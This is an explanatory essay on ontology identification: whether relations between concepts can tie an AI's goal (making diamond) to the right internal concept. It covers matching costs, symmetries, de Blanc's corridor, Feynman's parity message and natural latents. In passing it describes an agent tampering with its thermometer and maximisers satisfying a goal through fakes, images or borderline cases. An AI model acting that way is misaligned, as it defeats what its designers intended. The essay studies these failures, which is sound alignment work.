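# Can relational structure alone pin down which internal concept a goal refers to?

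## What it would mean to find a concept by its relations

Concept matching means working out which concept in one person, language or machine corresponds to which concept in another. People normally do it by asking each other or by pointing at things. Another method uses only the relations between concepts inside each system. If *dog* is close to *wolf* and far from *teaspoon* in one system, we look in the other for an item with the same relations to its own neighbours. Psychologists have tried this on human concepts and computer scientists on whole languages, and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how much it could establish, even in principle.

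In AI, the task comes up when someone has to specify what a machine's goal refers to. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The programmers know what they mean by diamond, but the machine has learned its own model of the world, which they see as numbers. Researchers can partly break those numbers up into units that track something recognisable. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few units drawn from a large stock. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used stocks of 16,000 and 65,000 units for a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) mentions stocks of millions. The units have no labels, so someone has to work out which one, if any, represents the diamond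 in the goal.

### Terms

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and categories that its model uses to describe the world. For example, a chemist's ontology includes carbon atoms, while a jeweller's includes carats and clarity. Designers may write an agent's goal in terms of the entities in its ontology. If the agent later replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

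The *relational structure* of a set of concepts is the pattern of distances, similarities, causal links and part-whole links that remains when the concepts' names are removed. For example, item 412 might be part of item 9 and nearer to item 30 than to item 77. The *counterpart* of a human concept is the concept in the AI's ontology, if there is one, that plays the same role there as the human concept plays in ours. Resemblance alone does not make two concepts counterparts. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) gives the example of two people, John and Joan. John's concept of an alligator may be a lot like Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond, because John also has a crocodile concept that fits hers better.

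The road-distance tables once printed in the back of atlases can illustrate the remaining terms. If the same table is printed in English and in Japanese, the town names can be paired so that every distance agrees. That pairing is an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one matching that preserves every relation. If the Japanese table is based on a different survey and its figures are a few kilometres off, the pairing is a near-isomorphism. A *symmetry*, or automorphism, is a relabelling of a single structure that leaves all its relations unchanged. In a table of three towns, each fifty kilometres from the other two, the names can be swapped in any order without changing the distances. An *anchor* is a correspondence that comes from outside the structure, such as a traveller's knowledge of which Japanese word means Oxford.

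For concepts, the distances often come from *embeddings*. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a word, a text or an image, chosen so that items people use or perceive in similar ways have nearby vectors. Embeddings learned from documents put "cat" near "dog" because the two words appear in similar sentences.

### The matching objective

Take N human concepts and N concepts in the AI. Let D1 be the table of distances among the human ones, so that D1[i, j] is the distance between concepts i and j, and let D2 be the same kind of table for the AI. A matching p assigns to each human concept i an AI concept p(i), with no two human concepts sharing one. Its cost is

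L(p) = Σ over i, j of (D1[i, j] − D2[p(i), p(j)])²

and the task is to choose the p with the lowest cost. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, state the problem in this form; a version that also allows fractional assignments goes by the name Gromov–Wasserstein. Nothing in the formula compares a human concept with an AI concept. It compares distances with distances, and a cost of zero means that p is an isomorphism.

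Four materials can be classified by how clear and how hard they are. Clay is opaque and soft, gelatine is clear and soft, steel is opaque and hard, and diamond is clear and hard. If opaque and clear are 4 apart, and soft and hard are 3 apart, the materials sit at the corners of a rectangle with diagonals of 5. If an AI has learned the same four concepts with the same distances, there are 24 ways to match its concepts to ours, and four of these preserve every distance. One is correct, one swaps hard with soft, one swaps clear with opaque, and one makes both swaps, which matches diamond with clay. An AI that used this last match to interpret the goal of filling the world with diamond would fill it with clay instead.

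Diamond is in fact a good deal harder than steel, so move its corner three further units along the hardness axis, in both systems.

| Pair | Rectangle | Diamond moved |
|---|---|---|
| clay–gelatine | 4 | 4 |
| clay–steel | 3 | 3 |
| gelatine–steel | 5 | 5 |
| gelatine–diamond | 3 | 6 |
| steel–diamond | 4 | 5 |
| clay–diamond | 5 | 7.2 |

Now only the correct match has a penalty of zero. The penalty is about 24 for exchanging hard with soft, about 56 for exchanging clear with opaque, and 40 for doing both. The remaining error with the lowest penalty, 8, confuses steel with gelatine but places diamond correctly.

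Ties like those on the rectangle arise whenever the structure has a symmetry. Xu and Kanan give a short proof that if σ is a symmetry of D1, applying σ and then p fits exactly as well as p alone. With k = σ(i) and l = σ(j), the sum that measures the fit runs over the same pairs in a different order, and every term is unchanged because σ preserves the distances in D1. As long as the symmetry is exact, neither a better optimiser nor more careful measurement of the same items can separate the tied matches. Separating them takes a change in the structure, like the one above, or an anchor. On the original rectangle a single label is enough, because only one of the four tied matches sends diamond to diamond. Evenly spaced hues on an idealised colour wheel also tie in this way, but Xu and Kanan found that real observers' judgements are uneven enough to break the tie.

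### Existence, uniqueness, recovery

Relations can pick out a concept only if three conditions hold, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold. The AI must have a counterpart to the concept (existence), only one matching must fit best (uniqueness), and some algorithm must be able to find that matching in a reasonable time (recovery).

Failures of existence, where a concept has no true counterpart, are easy to overlook because a finite list of matchings always has a best-scoring member, so the procedure always returns something. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's examples, two people share three concepts (mushroom, fungus and spores), and each has a fourth that the other lacks: *truffle* for Joan and *morel* for John. A matching that has to use every item will pair truffle with morel. That match may well be unique and easy to find, but it is still wrong. Their program, ABSURDIST,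 accepts a pair only when the support for it passes a threshold, and in a four-item test of this kind it left the unshared concepts unmatched. But someone has to choose the threshold, because the distances don't determine it.

An AI might lack a concept of diamond. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper, argues that a machine's concept of sentiment, for example, probably differs from ours in ways that another person's would not. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that such differences are less likely for everyday kinds such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to sort them than by the features people already use. It predicts that the main differences will be in physics and mathematics. Diamond is both an everyday kind, the stone in a ring, and a scientific one, carbon bound in a certain pattern.

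*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a theorem about when a counterpart must exist. It concerns two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever variables he uses to account for the dependence between the observations, if and only if her variable meets two conditions. The observations must be independent of each other once its value is fixed, and each observation alone must be enough to work out that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because every well-separated chunk of the gas reveals the same temperature and the chunks are independent given that temperature. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do. However, many sets of observations have no such variable, and the proof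 needs the two agents to agree on the observations and on how to divide them up, so the guarantee relies on that agreement as an anchor and does not come from relations alone.

The only problem in the rectangle example is that the best matching isn't unique. Every human concept has a counterpart and searching the 24 candidates takes no time, but four of them tie. Exact ties are rarer in messy data, but there a matching's agreement can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, compared embeddings they had built from text with embeddings built from labelled images. For each level of accuracy, they sampled up to 10,000 matchings and measured how well the two tables of similarities agreed under each. With ten concepts, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts,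 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300, as each concept's place among the others became more distinctive.

That is encouraging, and it is probably the best reason to take the idea seriously. But Roads and Love also found "misleading mappings", wrong matchings that score higher than the right one, so a single best match can exist and be false. Near misses also lowered the score only slightly. Swapping two members of one group, such as two fruits or two birds, lowered it by 0.16% on average, against 1.31% for a swap between groups. Mistaking a pear for an apple is a sensible error for a child learning words, but a near miss matters more for a goal about diamond, which could end up referring to cubic zirconia instead.

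Recovery can fail because there are too many matchings to check one by one. Twenty concepts allow about 2.4 quintillion. Clever search can skip most of these in favourable cases, but it seems not in all. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, proved that computing the lowest cost is NP-hard, both for one-to-one matchings and for the fractional version. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of concepts. Earlier papers had often asserted that the fractional version is NP-hard, but Breitung and colleagues could find no correct proof. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2026) independently proves the fractional result for squared differences, which the formula above uses.

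NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and an AI's concepts need not be the worst case. Results on random networks come closer to the typical case. The task is to match the nodes of a random network to those of a noisy copy whose node names have been shuffled. If the copy is exact, the best known algorithm takes only somewhat longer than polynomial time, as *Computational Lower Bounds for Correlated Random Graphs via Algorithmic Contiguity* (2025) notes. If the copy is noisy, the difficulty depends on s, the share of links in one network that also appear in the other. Massoulié surveys results for sparse networks in *Computational thresholds in high-dimensional statistics* (2025). In these networks, unlimited search can get a fixed fraction of the names right as soon as each node has more than one shared link on average. With ten links per node, that means any s above 0.1. But a broad class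 of fast methods, based on low-degree polynomials in the data, provably fails whenever s is below about 0.58. Between those two values, the networks contain enough information to recover some of the names, but no efficient way to do so is known. Massoulié calls this an "informational-computational gap".

Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations show a milder version. They scattered points over a square a thousand units wide, copied them with a little noise and used ABSURDIST to match the copies to the originals. With fifteen points and noise of 0.6%, it got 31% of the pairs right. Noise that small seldom brings one point near another, so the true match should nearly always have remained the best one, and the program probably caused most of the errors. Anchors helped here too, as giving the program one correct pair at the start raised accuracy well above the 35.6% expected if the hint had fixed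 only that pair.

### From concept to concept, and from concept to world

Suppose unit 40,112 turns out to be the AI's internal counterpart of our concept of diamond. For the AI's goal to be about diamond, that internal concept must also pick out the right stuff in the world, and a good match does not ensure that it does. Goldstone and Rogosky say explicitly that ABSURDIST can match Joan's mushroom concept to John's but cannot determine what either concept corresponds to outside their heads.

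The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks, feels and behaves like water, is made of XYZ instead of H2O. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on that planet have the same concepts in the same relations, so their concepts match perfectly. Yet Putnam argued that when each says "water is wet", the person on Earth is talking about H2O and the duplicate is talking about XYZ.

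Some concepts refer to nothing that exists, and matching their relations doesn't change that. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values connect to the world, discusses what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that has learned from human writing could easily have a concept of ghosts that matches ours in every relation, but there would be no ghosts for it to make happy. A subtler version of the problem arises even for diamond, which does exist. If the AI's distances all come from camera images, the unit whose neighbours best match diamond's may track the look of diamond, and a convincing picture in front of the lens would satisfy a goal that refers to that unit. The opposite failure is also possible, where one of the 65,000 units tracks real diamond wherever it is, but nobody can tell which unit it is.

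## A goal carried from a four-cell corridor to a five-cell one

De Blanc wanted to carry a goal from one ontology to another using relations alone, and he tried this on an example small enough to check by hand. He had bigger cases in mind, such as an agent whose designers tell it to keep a room at a set temperature and define temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model and may not appear at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it models, cites de Blanc on ontological crises like this one.

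One option is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room's temperature rather than the thermometer's reading, and an agent might tamper with the thermometer. The agent's utility function gives each state of the old model a number for how good it is, and he looks instead for a rule that translates this function into one on the states of the new model.

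### Two models and the maps between them

De Blanc considers only what he calls finite state models, in which the world has a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "left", and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the symbol. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, such as "wall", with probabilities that depend on the new state.

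Each model has a transition matrix T(x) for each motor symbol x, and one output matrix A. Column j of T(x) lists the probability of each next state after the agent does x in state j, and column j of A lists the probability of each sensor symbol in state j. The old model's matrices are written T0 and A0, and the new model's T1 and A1.

A map φ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, and the new state gets that old state's utility. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so a new state may map to two old states with probability one half each, and its utility is then the average of theirs.

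De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renumbering the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He expects near-isomorphism to be the usual case, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other. This assumes that most old concepts have counterparts, which is less obvious for atoms than for rooms.

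To measure how close a map comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second map from the old model to the new. He writes it φ⁻¹, but it need not undo φ exactly, so we will call it ψ. He then borrows bisimulation from computer science, which here means that each model can stand in for the other. If we start in some state of the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, take action x there, and translate back with ψ, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In other words, ψ T0(x) φ should be close to T1(x). The sensor predictions should agree too, so A0 φ should be close to A1. The same should hold with the two models exchanged.

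For closeness he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a column of true probabilities and q the approximation to it, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over the entries. It is zero when the columns agree and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. With D for the total over all columns, φ and ψ should minimise

Σ over x of D(T1(x) ‖ ψ T0(x) φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + Σ over x of D(T0(x) ‖ φ T1(x) ψ) + D(A0 ‖ A1 ψ)

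De Blanc's printed formula also puts the output matrices between both maps, but matrices of those sizes can't be multiplied. His verbal description gives the terms above.

### The corridor

The agent at first believes it is in a corridor of four cells, a to d. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it pushes against an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so d has utility 1 and the other cells have utility 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells, 1 to 5.

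Most people would say the agent should now stand in cell 5. De Blanc accepts that cell 4 is just about defensible, because the corridor is longer than expected, and calls any other answer counterintuitive.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and making small changes as long as they help. The search found several local optima, places where no small change helps although better maps exist elsewhere. These were the best maps from ten runs:

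| New cell | Old cell under φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | a |
| 2 | b |
| 3 | b (0.503) or c (0.496) |
| 4 | c |
| 5 | d |

| Old cell | New cell under ψ |
|---|---|
| a | 1 |
| b | 2 (0.715), 3 (0.270) or 1 (0.014) |
| c | 4 (0.715), 3 (0.283) or 1 (0.001) |
| d | 5 |

The mapping matches the ends of one corridor to the ends of the other and divides the extra cell, cell 3, about equally between b and c. The translated utility is correctly 1 for cell 5 and 0 for the rest. A goal of standing in b would have translated less precisely, with utility 1 for cell 2 and about a half for cell 3.

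The two models fit together less closely than the tidy outcome suggests, though this doesn't harm a goal at an end of the corridor. An agent in cell 4 that moves left will reach cell 3. If the same move is traced through the old four-cell model, cell 4 becomes c, the move leads to b, and b translates back to cell 3 only 27% of the time. De Blanc remarks that translating from either model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is fair for the four-cell model, where b returns to itself with probability 0.85, but cell 3 in the five-cell model does so with a probability of only 0.28. With natural logarithms, the whole criterion comes to about 6.9 for these maps, where a perfect match would score zero.

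Finding the two maps is already a little difficult at this size. Together they have 31 free parameters, and de Blanc had to restart the search to get past local optima. Maps between two models with a thousand states each would have about two million. De Blanc says the method isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies.

### What the shared symbols contribute

De Blanc's first requirement removes the names of the states but leaves those of the motor and sensor symbols. Both models use the same symbols, which he describes as "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment". The criterion compares "left" in the old model only with "left" in the new one, and likewise for "I see the right end". These five shared symbols anchor the comparison between the two corridors, which have nine cells in total.

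The sensor symbols alone determine how this goal translates. Only d produces the right-end reading in the old model, and only cell 5 produces it in the new one. If φ sent cell 5 entirely to some other cell, a reading that the agent is certain to get there would have zero probability, and the criterion would be infinite. The defensible answer of stopping one cell short fails for the same reason, since sending cell 4 to d would predict a right-end reading where there is none. The transitions only determine how the middle cells map. This is slightly odd for a paper that rejects goals defined by the agent's inputs, although the translated goal is still about a place and not a reading.

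De Blanc doesn't consider what happens without the anchors, but a short calculation shows that reversing the match leaves the criterion's total unchanged. Suppose the symbols can also be paired freely, so that "left" in one model can correspond to "right" in the other. Let J be the matrix that reverses the order of the five cells. Reversing the corridor exchanges left and right, so T1(left) = J T1(right) J, and A1 J is A1 with the two end readings exchanged. Replacing φ with φJ and ψ with Jψ, and exchanging the symbols to match, turns every comparison in the criterion into one of the original comparisons, possibly with its rows and columns reordered, which doesn't affect the total.

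The mirrored maps therefore have exactly the same score as the original ones, about 6.9. But they send cell 1 to d and cell 5 to a, so cell 1 gets the utility of 1, and an agent using them would walk to the left end and stay there. If the new corridor also had four cells, both matches would be perfect, with a score of zero, but would still put the goal at opposite ends.

Two motor symbols and three sensor symbols can be paired across the models in twelve ways. For two four-cell corridors, only the correct pairing and its full mirror image allow a perfect match. Fixing the motor symbols alone is enough to rule out the mirror image, and so is fixing either of the end readings. Fixing the reading that means "neither end" doesn't help, because both pairings match that reading in the same way.

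The same trade-off arises in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act from rewards. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) points out that ordinary bisimulation compares states under identical actions and so can't represent an environment's symmetries. A looser version matches actions by role, so a left move in one state can count as the same move as a right move in another. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) draws the same contrast. Here the mirror image is useful, because an agent can apply what it learns about one half of a problem to the other half. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole, where leaning left and leaning right are the same situation reflected. This works because the symmetries also leave the reward unchanged. An upright pole is equally good from either side, whereas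 the corridor goal favours one end.

A simulated robot has made the same mistake as in the corridor example. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021), Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues trained a two-legged walker to imitate a running cheetah, although the two bodies have different states and actions. The only training signal was the Gromov–Wasserstein cost of matching the walker's states and actions to the cheetah's. The walker learned to move, but whether it went forward or backward depended on the random seed. The paper's theorem allows for this, since it guarantees the best behaviour only up to a transformation that preserves distances. In a mirrored maze, the same ambiguity didn't matter, because every behaviour that matched the expert's distances was as good as the expert's. For cases where it does matter, Fickinger and colleagues suggest trying several seeds,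 but someone must then provide an anchor by looking at the walkers and picking the one going the right way. *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (2022) provides anchors from the start, as loose pairings between the states or actions of two agents.

Keeping the symbols fixed is reasonable in de Blanc's case, a robot that revises its model while its wheels and camera stay the same. He lists replaced sensors and motors as an open problem. Matching a person's concepts to a machine's looks more like that problem, because the two have different bodies. The match would have to rely on any inputs they share, such as written text.

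### Left and right by message alone

In 1964 the science writer Martin Gardner described a version of this puzzle. Two civilisations can exchange messages but can't observe any object in common, and one wants to explain to the other which side is left. Gardner called it the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, an attempt begun in 1960 to contact life beyond Earth.

The physicist Richard Feynman (1957) had already asked how to tell a being on another planet which side your heart is on. Magnets can't settle the question, because the rule for which end of a current-carrying coil is north refers to a particular hand. Someone who had left and right exchanged would swap the names of the poles as well and never notice. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* recounts a 1964 lecture in which Feynman turned the puzzle into a telephone call with a Martian. Height is easy to convey as a multiple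 of the size of a hydrogen atom. Sugar from beets rotates polarised light in a definite direction, but the Martian has no beets, and life there may have started with the opposite kind of molecule.

As far as physicists knew until the end of 1956, no message could have worked. Every known law held equally well in a mirror, so swapping left and right was a symmetry of everything the two sides could describe. Then *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reported an exception. The team cooled radioactive cobalt-60 to within about 0.003 degrees of absolute zero, aligned its nuclei in a magnetic field and counted the electrons emitted along the spin axis. Mirror symmetry required equal numbers in both directions, but more electrons came out against the direction of spin than along it. NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics* describes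 how the count began high and fell to its normal level as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. With the field reversed, the count began low and rose.

Feynman turned the result into instructions for placing the heart in a model of a person. The builder stands the model so that the cobalt emits its electrons from foot to head, then runs a current of electrons through a wire from the face to the back of the head. The magnetic field pushes the wire to the left, and the heart goes on that side. The two parties must already share words for cobalt, electron and wire, but they don't need a common object.

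The tie breaks here without an anchor because the structure itself is asymmetric. The corridor could be asymmetric too. If the floor at the right end were sticky, so that half of all attempts to leave it failed, and both models included this, the mirror image would predict a sticky left end. It would then no longer fit, even with every symbol free.

Feynman noticed that his instructions left one ambiguity. A being made of antimatter would follow them exactly and put the heart on the wrong side, and in 1957 he could see no way to find out which kind of matter the being was made of. In 1964 physicists discovered that this remaining symmetry also fails slightly, in the decay of particles called neutral kaons, so in principle a longer message can settle which kind of matter it is.

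## Describing diamond by how its parts are bound

Feynman's alien needs only a list of parts and an account of how they behave, not a sample from Earth. A programmer who can't read an AI's model could try the same with diamond, by writing down what diamond is made of and how the parts connect, then searching the model for whatever fits. This search would rely on the relations inside a single model, whereas De Blanc's corridor relied on symbols that both models shared.

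### Why diamond

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks for a program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows, given a computer of almost unlimited power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, whereas human values are complicated. If diamond is hard to specify too, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is difficult to specify a goal.

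He counts the carbon atoms that are covalently bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons, and each one adds to the total for as long as it stays bound this way. His definition originally required three neighbours, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, queried it. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so the uncorrected goal would have been to fill the universe with graphite.

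Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky founded, describes two obstacles that remain even with the right number. First, we may not know what diamond ultimately consists of (an unknown substrate). Carbon nuclei contain protons and protons contain quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Second, we may know exactly what diamond is but not where to find it in the AI's model (an unknown representation). According to the article, changes of representation are likely to cause trouble first, because an AI will probably find a more efficient way to encode diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

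The article illustrates the representation problem with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its inputs, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The programmers can interpret each program's output, which is a prediction of what the webcam will show, but they can't interpret its internal workings. One program might predict the webcam by simulating another universe, finding an advanced civilisation there and giving it a motive to guess the next bit. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to decode that civilisation's thoughts and look for something resembling our concept of diamond.

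### An agent that believes only in atoms

Programmers could avoid this by allowing only models in a format they can read. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent whose hypotheses are all simulated worlds of classical atoms. In these worlds, carbon has type number 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. In the article's example, the agent also has unlimited computing power, a known link between each simulated world and the agent's webcam, and rules of physics adjusted to fit everything the programmers have seen.

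The agent then observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons plus some electrons, and carry on making diamond. The agent can't draw that conclusion, because it has no hypotheses of that kind. Its simplest explanation is a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. It therefore tries to maximise diamond in the world outside that imagined computer. It would regard the diamonds we know as simulations, and its utility function would assign them no value.

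Adding quark-based worlds to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough. If the utility function finds no type-6 atoms in such a world, it returns zero whatever the agent does. The agent chooses by averaging utility over all the worlds it considers possible, so a world where every action scores the same has no effect on its choice. Even with overwhelming evidence for quarks, it would choose its actions based only on the tiny remaining chance that carbon is fundamental.

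The missing step is a rule for reattaching the goal to the new model, which Arbital calls utility rebinding. The article says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. This slightly overstates the gap, because de Blanc's criterion is such a formula, though nobody could use it on a model of the universe.

### Six, six and six

A description of diamond in terms of smaller parts might survive a change of model, because the programmers could repeat the same search each time. Arbital suggests looking for things W, each made of six smaller things X near six Y and six Z, with shared Xs binding each W to four similar things in a tetrahedral structure. We can tell that the Ws are carbon atoms, the Xs electrons, and the Ys and Zs protons and neutrons, but the search program would have only unlabelled categories. It would still need to recognise the relations "made of", "near" and "bound" in the AI's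 format, and knowing those in advance is already a kind of anchor.

The binding pattern alone fits far too many materials. Silicon and germanium crystallise in the same pattern as diamond, and so does grey tin, the brittle form that tin takes below about 13 °C. The bonds in grey tin are nearly twice as long as those in diamond, but a description by connections leaves out lengths. Even ordinary ice fits if hydrogen bonds count, since each water molecule is linked to four others at the corners of a tetrahedron. An AI with this version of the goal would have little reason to use carbon, because silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by mass and carbon much less than one per cent.

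Read strictly, however, the same description fits no real crystal. Suppose "similar" only means "also bound to four similar things". An atom on the surface has fewer than four neighbours, so it doesn't qualify. The atoms just below it then have fewer than four similar neighbours, so they don't qualify either, and the same reasoning rules out each deeper layer until no atoms are left. To avoid this, the search has to first identify carbon atoms by their parts and then count the bonds between them.

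Counting parts also rules out silicon, germanium and tin, which have 14, 32 and 50 protons. But it rules out some diamond too, because about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons rather than six. (The article's example is carbon-14, which has eight, but only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14.) An atom in a diamond passes the full test only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, which has a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 0.946. So roughly one atom in nineteen in an ordinary diamond would fail. An AI using this test would have a reason to remove the carbon-13 before making diamond, although those atoms count under Yudkowsky's definition.

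Allowing any number of neutrons isn't enough to repair the description, which doesn't distinguish Ys from Zs. It can then only require six of one and any number of the other. Boron-11, with six neutrons and five protons, also fits if it gains a sixth electron, which lets it form four bonds as carbon does. We could exclude it by adding that Xs are electrically attracted to Ys and not to Zs, a relation that any model of chemistry should contain.

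Even the number of electrons in a carbon atom depends on the model's counting rule. A carbon atom in diamond has two electrons to itself and shares eight with its neighbours. That makes six if each shared pair is split equally between the two atoms, and ten if all the shared electrons are counted in full. A quantum model may not assign electrons to individual atoms.

Antimatter diamond and simulated diamond are two more false matches that pass the full count. Antimatter diamond would consist of antiprotons, antineutrons and positrons bound in the same pattern, and all the evidence physicists have indicates that it would be just as hard and clear. If a computer simulation of diamond is detailed enough, and the AI's model of the computer includes what it is simulating, the search will find simulated atoms with six protons, six neutrons and six electrons.

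| Candidate | Bound to four similar things | Six, six and six | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, germanium, grey tin | fits | doesn't fit | description too short |
| Carbon-13 in diamond | fits | doesn't fit | boundary case |
| Hexagonal diamond | fits | fits | boundary case |
| Antimatter diamond | fits | fits | symmetry |
| Simulated diamond | fits | fits | description too short, but hard to extend |

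### Which errors a longer description could fix

Antimatter comes closest to a true symmetry. In every experiment so far, the laws of physics stay the same if we swap matter and antimatter, reflect everything in a mirror and reverse the direction of time. Adding more detail about the inside of the crystal is therefore unlikely to help much in telling diamond from its antimatter counterpart. Their surroundings do differ, since the observable universe appears to contain almost no antimatter. A programmer could also require diamond to be made of the same sort of matter as the AI's computer, but that uses the computer as an anchor.

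Swapping Y and Z is also a symmetry of the original description. This is harmless because there are six of each, so either labelling picks out the same atoms.

A longer description was enough to exclude silicon. In principle one could also exclude simulated diamond, but it is hard to say what to add. Adding that diamond scratches glass doesn't help, because simulated diamond scratches simulated glass. We might require the parts to be fundamental, which was in effect the rule of the agent that believed only in atoms, but this excludes real diamond, because protons contain quarks. The description would have to distinguish the way a proton consists of quarks from the way a simulated proton consists of charges in a memory chip. People find this distinction easy, but nobody has written it as a relation that a program could check in an unfamiliar model.

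Carbon-13 is different because we already know all the relevant facts. It forms the same bonds as carbon-12 and is slightly heavier. Whether it counts as diamond depends on what the person who set the goal wanted. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which is really a question about how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide that. Hexagonal diamond is a similar case. It has the same bonds as ordinary diamond, so it satisfies Yudkowsky's definition, but its layers are stacked differently, so a jeweller might not call it diamond.

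Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems that need different methods. Some come from a change in how finely the model describes the world, and others from a change in context. The discovery of neutrons, for example, made the description finer by splitting the category "carbon" into several. A matching procedure can detect this split, but it can't determine which of the new categories we value.

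In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, and they want it to report truthfully if someone swaps the stone for a fake. They deliberately leave out borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the atoms one at a time with new carbon over many years. This seems reasonable for a guard, but less so for an AI that maximises the amount of diamond. A maximiser will look for whatever is easiest to make that still counts as diamond, and that may well be a borderline case.

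Commenters on the Alignment Forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification* discuss a related puzzle. If a procedure learns from people's answers to factual questions and then classifies cases that depend on their values, it must have got information about those values from somewhere. One commenter suggests that the information came from assuming a true boundary existed. That seems right, at least for carbon-13.

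### Whether there is a diamond category to find

All these searches depend on the model containing something to find, ideally a ready-made category. Arbital describes an imagined AI whose hypotheses represent objects, causes and groups of similar things in a language that the programmers understand. The programmers hope that the simplest hypothesis that predicts the AI's inputs would already include diamond, perhaps as "Category #803,844". The search could then go through a list of categories instead of the workings of an arbitrary program.

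We have good reason to expect such a category, because the properties of diamond occur together. A clear stone with a density of 3.52 grams per cubic centimetre probably also has a refractive index of 2.42, scratches sapphire and conducts heat about five times as well as copper. An agent that has to predict how stones behave would save a lot of effort by using one variable for all these properties.

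Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents makes this argument precise. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, X-ray the left and right halves of a stone, and they agree on the probability of every pair of results. Alice has a variable Λ for whether the stone is diamond, and she can work out its value from either half alone. Bob describes stones with some other variable, M. We know only that once M is fixed, the result from one half doesn't help predict the result from the other.

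For any fixed value of M, the answer Alice would get from the left half is independent of the answer she would get from the right. But the two answers always agree, because both halves belong to the same stone. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of M goes with just one answer. Bob's variable therefore determines whether the stone is diamond, even if he has never heard of diamond.

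Small errors do only a little damage. Let L and R be the results from the two halves. Write H(Λ | M) for the uncertainty about Λ that remains once M is known, and I(L; R | M) for the information that the halves still share given M, both measured in bits. A short calculation gives

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(L; R | M) + H(Λ | L) + H(Λ | R)

If the halves still share 0.01 bits and each half alone leaves 0.02 bits of doubt about Λ, then M leaves at most 0.05 bits of doubt. A test that is wrong for one stone in 180 leaves about the same amount.

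The theorem also requires Alice's variable to account for everything the halves have in common. A yes or no to "is it diamond?" doesn't meet this condition. Even in a stone known to be diamond, a warm left half suggests a warm right half, and in a single crystal, the rows of atoms run the same way in both. To meet the condition, a variable would have to record temperature and orientation too. The proof that M determines Λ doesn't use this condition, but the condition gives uniqueness. If Alice and Bob both have variables that meet all the requirements, each variable determines the other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled.

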